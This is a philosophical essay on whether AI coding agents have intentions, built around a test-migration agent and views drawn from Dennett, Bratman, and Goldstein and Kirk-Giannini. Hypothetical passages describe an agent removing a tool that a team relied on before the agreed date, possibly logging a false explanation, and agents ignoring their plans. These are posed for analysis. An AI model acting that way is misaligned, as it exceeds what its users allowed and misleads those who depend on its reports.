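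Nanay (2006) observes in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* that Dennett's strategy is surprising, because he denies that anyone has a deeper kind of intentionality than the derived kind a computer has. The drawback is that there may be no fact about what a person's thoughts mean beyond the interpretation that makes best sense of what they are for. Philosophers such as John Searle and Jerry Fodor readily accept this about drinks machines but refuse to accept it about people.

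Dennett concedes that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, whereas the robot's builder knew what she wanted. This difference matters to the question of whose commitment a plan expresses. The migration agent's purposes trace back to an employee who wants the tests moved, whereas tracing a person's purposes back through evolution leads to nobody who had them first. Dennett's reply therefore undermines the second premise, that real intentions must be underived, but it does not show that the employee's intention is any less important.

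The robot case also shows a separate weakness in the third premise. A purpose can begin with one party and develop in another until the first would no longer recognise it. If the robot spends a century on a project that the sleeper never imagined and would have forbidden, it is hard to call the project hers.

The philosopher Fred Dretske took a position between these two. In correspondence that Dennett quotes, Dretske says an artifact couldn't have original intentionality when new but could acquire it by learning from its surroundings. Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when the meaning is fixed. A language model has something like that line, because its weights stop changing when training ends. On Dretske's view, then, a trained model might have states with meaning of their own. The plan file has learned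 nothing, so the meaning of its words would still depend on its readers, including the model.

### Control by code

Someone could accept all of Dennett's reply and still think that the migration agent is more like a puppet than like his robot:

1. A person has an intention of her own only if she controls when it guides her and what counts as carrying it out.
2. In a scaffold, code determines when the plan reaches the model, and often what counts as done.
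3. Engineers wrote the code and can change it.
4. The intention is therefore the engineers' and not the agent's.

The second premise is true of many scaffolds. Some enforce the order of the steps or prevent the agent from stopping, and engineers remove these parts when a new model no longer needs them.

But the first premise implies that some people lack intentions they plainly have. A man who relies on an alarm to take his tablets at eight doesn't control when he thinks of them, but he still intends to take them, even if his wife set the alarm. A doctoral student intends to finish her thesis even though her examiners decide when it is finished. The man shows his intention by what he does when the alarm rings, such as going to the pharmacy if the packet is empty.

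Agents do much of this work themselves. In the migration example, the model chose the seven steps and could revise them. No engineer decided that it should check the exchange rates, and the scaffold's developers probably didn't know that refunds_test existed.

The comparison with alarms is limited because people sometimes act without a reminder, while the migration agent does nothing until code starts it. The argument is also stronger when code determines whether the agent continues, as well as when it starts. A man who takes his tablets when the alarm rings may well intend to take them. But if a nurse has to keep him in the room every evening until he swallows them, she is the one who is persisting.

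Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) offer a test in *AI Wellbeing* that helps to separate these cases. They argue that nobody credits a marionette with beliefs and desires, however lifelike its behaviour, because the explanation for each thing it does depends on the puppeteer's thoughts about that very behaviour. They apply the same test to characters in a novel, whose every move the novelist has thought about.

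Most of what a coding agent does is unlike this. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides from Sorbonne Université, says that no designer's beliefs about a particular output explain why the agent produced it. For example, nobody had the agent's edit to refunds_test in mind. A plugin that sends the agent back to work is closer to a puppeteer's string, because an engineer wrote it expecting agents to try to stop early. So the marionette test can give different results for different parts of the same job. The agent's choice of steps passes easily, but somebody else's expectations may explain much of its persistence.

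### Who has to explain

Suppose the payments team has arranged its week on the understanding that the old testing tool will stay until Friday, and the agent removes it on Wednesday. Somebody owes the team an explanation, and few people would say that it is the agent. This suggests a third argument:

1. Anyone who is committed to a plan and drops it owes an explanation to those who relied on it.
2. Only a person can owe an explanation.
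3. The agent is not a person.
4. The agent is therefore not committed to the plan, and if anyone is, it is the people behind the agent.

"Person" has to include companies here, since they owe explanations too. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* distinguishes three roles that the people involved can hold. The *owner* keeps the agent running and can shut it down. The *principal* is the party on whose behalf the agent acts, under a mandate that the principal can revoke. The *delegator* assigns a particular task. A software vendor might own the migration agent, with the customer's company as its principal and the employee as the delegator. While the mandate stands, it makes the principal answerable for the agent's behaviour. If nobody holds a mandate, the owner is responsible.

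The argument from control implies that the commitment belongs to the engineers who wrote the scaffold, while the argument from accountability implies that it belongs mainly to the customer, who may never have seen the code. This difference makes it harder to defend the idea that the commitment belongs to "designers and users" as a group.

The best reply is that having an intention and being answerable for it are different things. A three-year-old who hides a biscuit to eat after her nap intends to eat it, but she owes nobody an account of her plan. Neither does an adult who privately decides to learn Portuguese and later gives up. People can also be answerable for intentions they never had, as a new minister may be when she has to explain why her department dropped a project she had never heard of.

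The first premise is therefore true of promises but not of intentions in general, and "commitment" can mean either. Commitment in Bratman's sense doesn't depend on whether anyone else has a claim on the person. An agent might be committed in this sense even if only the company had a duty to explain. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* combines the two in this way, counting intent among the five elements that any agent must have at least in part while tying a delegated agent's conduct to its principal.

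An agent can also give an explanation without being obliged to. It can write "removed the old tool because no script calls it" in a log, and the payments team may find this useful. But if the explanation is false, the team will complain to the company, which may be what matters most in practice. The team will do this even if the agent has intentions.

### Agents that store beliefs, desires and plans

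The replies so far only remove reasons for denying that agents can have intentions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a positive case for something close to the claim that they can. They discuss *language agents*, whose scaffolds store beliefs, desires, plans and observations as ordinary sentences and pass them to the model. In their view, such agents act much as everyday psychology predicts, pursuing what they want in light of what they believe.

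Their main example, now historical, is *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Park and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to run 25 characters in a simulated town called Smallville. Each character had a text file, the memory stream, that began with its backstory and goals and grew as it observed things. When the character had to act, code retrieved entries based on how recent they were, how relevant they were to the situation, and how important the model had rated each one. From time to time the model drew general conclusions from recent entries and added them to the file. The model also wrote a plan for each day, which the character could change as events required.

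One character started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It went around town inviting the other characters, asked what they would like to do there, and included their suggestions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that its behaviour would be very hard to explain without mentioning the goal. They then consider the leading theories of belief and desire. On some theories, wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Others require a stored representation of what is wanted that helps to cause behaviour. The character fits both kinds of theory well, because its goal is a sentence in a file and that sentence affects what it does.

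Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, say that a sentence in a file is a desire, a belief or a plan because of the role the program gives it. Being written in English isn't enough. Suppose an engineer accidentally swapped two labels, so that the code marked every "pending" step as finished when it passed the file to the model. The file would still read like a plan to remove an old tool, but the agent would never remove it. Researchers therefore have to check in each scaffold whether a stored plan has the right role. Agents have ignored plans in their own contexts, which is evidence that stored plans often lack that role.

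In *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing*, Bradley (2025) argues that looking closely at what language agents do and how they are built raises doubts about whether they have the relevant mental states. He also thinks the debate needs to engage more deeply with existing work on what beliefs and desires are.

The Sorbonne slides describe a more specific objection from the philosopher Patrick Butlin. Butlin accepts that Smallville's characters are agents, because they can learn to produce outputs that serve their goals. But he denies that representing a goal is enough for desiring it. He borrows Warren Quinn's case of a man whose state makes him turn on any radio he sees, though he sees no good in doing so. The state causes the same behaviour as a desire would, but it is cut off from everything else the man cares about, and he doesn't seem to have any reason to turn on radios.

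Butlin therefore adds two conditions. First, a desire must take part in real practical reasoning, and whether language models do any is an open empirical question. Second, it must belong to a set that the agent acquired and can revise in ways that tend to make its desires cohere, for instance by giving up one that keeps frustrating the others. The characters in Smallville fail the second condition because their designers fixed their goals, and their reflection works on memories without changing those goals.

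Butlin's conditions concern desires, and a planned step is not a desire. The migration agent was given its goal, but it worked out step 5 from what the goal required, and it can drop that step if it conflicts with another. The second condition therefore counts much more heavily against the agent's goal than against its steps. In the party example, researchers likewise wrote the goal into the character's description, but nobody told the character whom to invite first.

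### Ends from people, means from the agent

This points to a view in which people supply the goal and the policy of persisting with it, while the system of model and files supplies and revises the means. In the migration example, the employee decided that the tests should move, and engineers arranged for the agent to keep going without asking. The agent came up with the step "Check the exchange rates before moving more files", and if anyone intended that step overnight, the agent did.

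Bratman's planning theory allows for this, because the sub-plans that fill in a larger plan are plans too. In humans, though, the larger plan and its sub-plans usually belong to the same person.

Firms are different because the employees who carry out a plan have intentions of their own. For example, item 9 on a firm's checklist for closing the monthly accounts might be to compare the bank statement with the ledger. The employee working through the checklist may have no idea why the firm wants this done before item 10, and may not care whether the accounts close on time. The firm is committed to closing the accounts, but she still intends to compare the two and finds her own way of doing it.

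Bratman's 2022 book, *Shared and Institutional Agency*, explains how this can work. In a review, Roth (2023) describes the book's picture of an institution as a web of social rules, including rules of procedure that settle conflicts between its parts. For each rule, a core group of people share an intention to treat it as a standard, while others follow it for their own reasons, such as convenience, without sharing that intention. The employee with the checklist may be one of these others, to whom the firm's rule applies even though they don't share its purpose.

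Bratman goes further and argues that the institution itself can have intentions. A decision that comes out of its procedures can do what an intention does in a person, such as prompting the search for means and blocking projects that conflict with it. He thinks this is enough, even though the institution has few other mental states and its members may have incompatible reasons for the decision. Roth is less sure, because a person's intention belongs to a rich background of other states, and something that plays the same role in a community might not be a mental state. Bratman answers that the background does exist, spread across the attitudes of the people who take part.

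On that answer, if the company has resolved to change its testing tool, its staff supply the background for that intention, and the agent needn't share it. Like the employee, the agent can work at the edge of the rule. But the employee complies for the sake of her wages or her record at work, so following the firm's plan serves other aims in her life. The migration agent has no such aims of its own that following the list would serve, unless training has given it some, so it is harder to say that it follows the plan for reasons of its own.

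Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would resist Bratman's conclusion about firms. If Microsoft sues Google, they argue, some lawyer has to file the papers, and the explanation depends on that lawyer's beliefs about what Microsoft is doing. By the marionette test, Microsoft has no real beliefs or desires. Someone could therefore hold that the migration agent has a plan while the company that deployed it has none. Anyone who combines their position with the divided view should attribute the end to particular people, such as the employee and her manager, rather than to the firm.

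The divided view has two difficulties. One is that the line between ends and means depends on how specific the request is. The employee who asks for "the tests to run under the new tool" has set a fairly definite end. Anthropic's engineer, who asked for a game maker in one sentence, left much of the end to the planner. An agent that fills in a vague request is deciding what to achieve as well as how.

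The other is that the end and the persistence may come from different people. The engineer who wrote the code that keeps the agent working wants agents in general to finish their jobs and knows nothing about these tests. The employee wants these tests moved but may not know that such code exists. If the model keeps going without such code, the persistence comes from training, and the people who trained it are even further from the job. None of these people has both the end and the persistence, as the furniture-builder does when he goes back to work after lunch. The employee comes closest, because she can stop the job or change its aim and will probably notice if it never gets done.

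### One dropped step

In a simple version of the migration, a user tells an agent to move the billing tests to the new tool and says nothing else. The agent writes a seven-step plan, and step 5 is to remove the old tool. On Tuesday, a session deletes step 5 because the request didn't mention removing anything. On Wednesday, a new session finds a project guideline against leaving unused tools installed and puts step 5 back.

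The user has never thought about step 5, so the restored line expresses no particular human purpose, which is a problem for the argument from meaning. A defender could appeal to the people who wrote the guideline, or to the user's general wish for a tidy job. The argument from control explains why the list appeared in Wednesday's session, since code put it there, but code neither deleted the step nor restored it. The argument from accountability still holds, because the company must explain any trouble that removing the tool causes, even though nobody in the company made the decision.

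On the language-agent position, the agent dropped part of its plan and then took it up again, as a person might change her mind twice. This assumes that both sessions belong to one agent; otherwise, Wednesday's session reversed a different agent's decision. On the divided view, the user's goal stayed the same throughout, and both sessions were free to adjust the means. If the user had asked for the old tool to be removed, removing it would have been part of the goal, and Tuesday's session would not have been free to delete the step.

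The table below changes the case in three ways to show further differences. In the first column, an engineer removes the code that reminds the model of its list. In the second, a colleague of the user writes the list. In the third, step 5 is still pending when the user writes that the old tool must stay until March.

| View | Reminder code removed | Colleague writes the list | List conflicts with the user's message |
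|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose derives from people | The user still intends the migration, and the list still means the same | No change in kind, though the steps now express the colleague's purposes | The message counts, because it shows what the user now wants |
| Code controls the agent | Persistence across sessions should stop | No difference if the same code presents the list | The agent should follow whichever text the code favours |
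| Only persons are answerable | The company still answers, and may ask the engineer why the code went | The colleague may share responsibility | The company must explain if the agent removes the tool |
| Language agents have plans | The list stops being the agent's plan unless something else brings it back to the model | It becomes the agent's plan once it plays that role | The agent should revise its plan to fit what it has learned |
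| People set ends, the agent sets means | The user's end survives, but the agent may lose its means | The agent supplies only the details that the list leaves open | The user's new condition overrides step 5, and the agent reworks the rest |

Most of these entries are about how to describe the case, and no experiment could decide between them. The user's overnight intention, for example, would survive any change to the scaffold. A researcher could test a few of the others. If the agent looks for its list after the reminder code is removed, code doesn't fully control its persistence, at least in that scaffold. If it follows a colleague's list exactly as it follows its own, that is no problem for Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who think a sentence's role matters more than its author, but it is more of a problem for anyone who thinks an agent stands by its plans because it made them.

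The conflict with the user's message is the most useful test, but the later steps show more than whether the agent leaves the old tool installed, which is compatible with nearly every view. Step 6 is to update the build server, which will have to support both tools for a while because the old one is staying until March. If the agent leaves the old tool alone but sets up the server for only the new one, it has obeyed the message as an isolated order. If it changes step 6 without being asked, it has adopted a goal from the user and revised its own plan to fit, as the employee would if the firm changed one item on her checklist and left the next one out of date.
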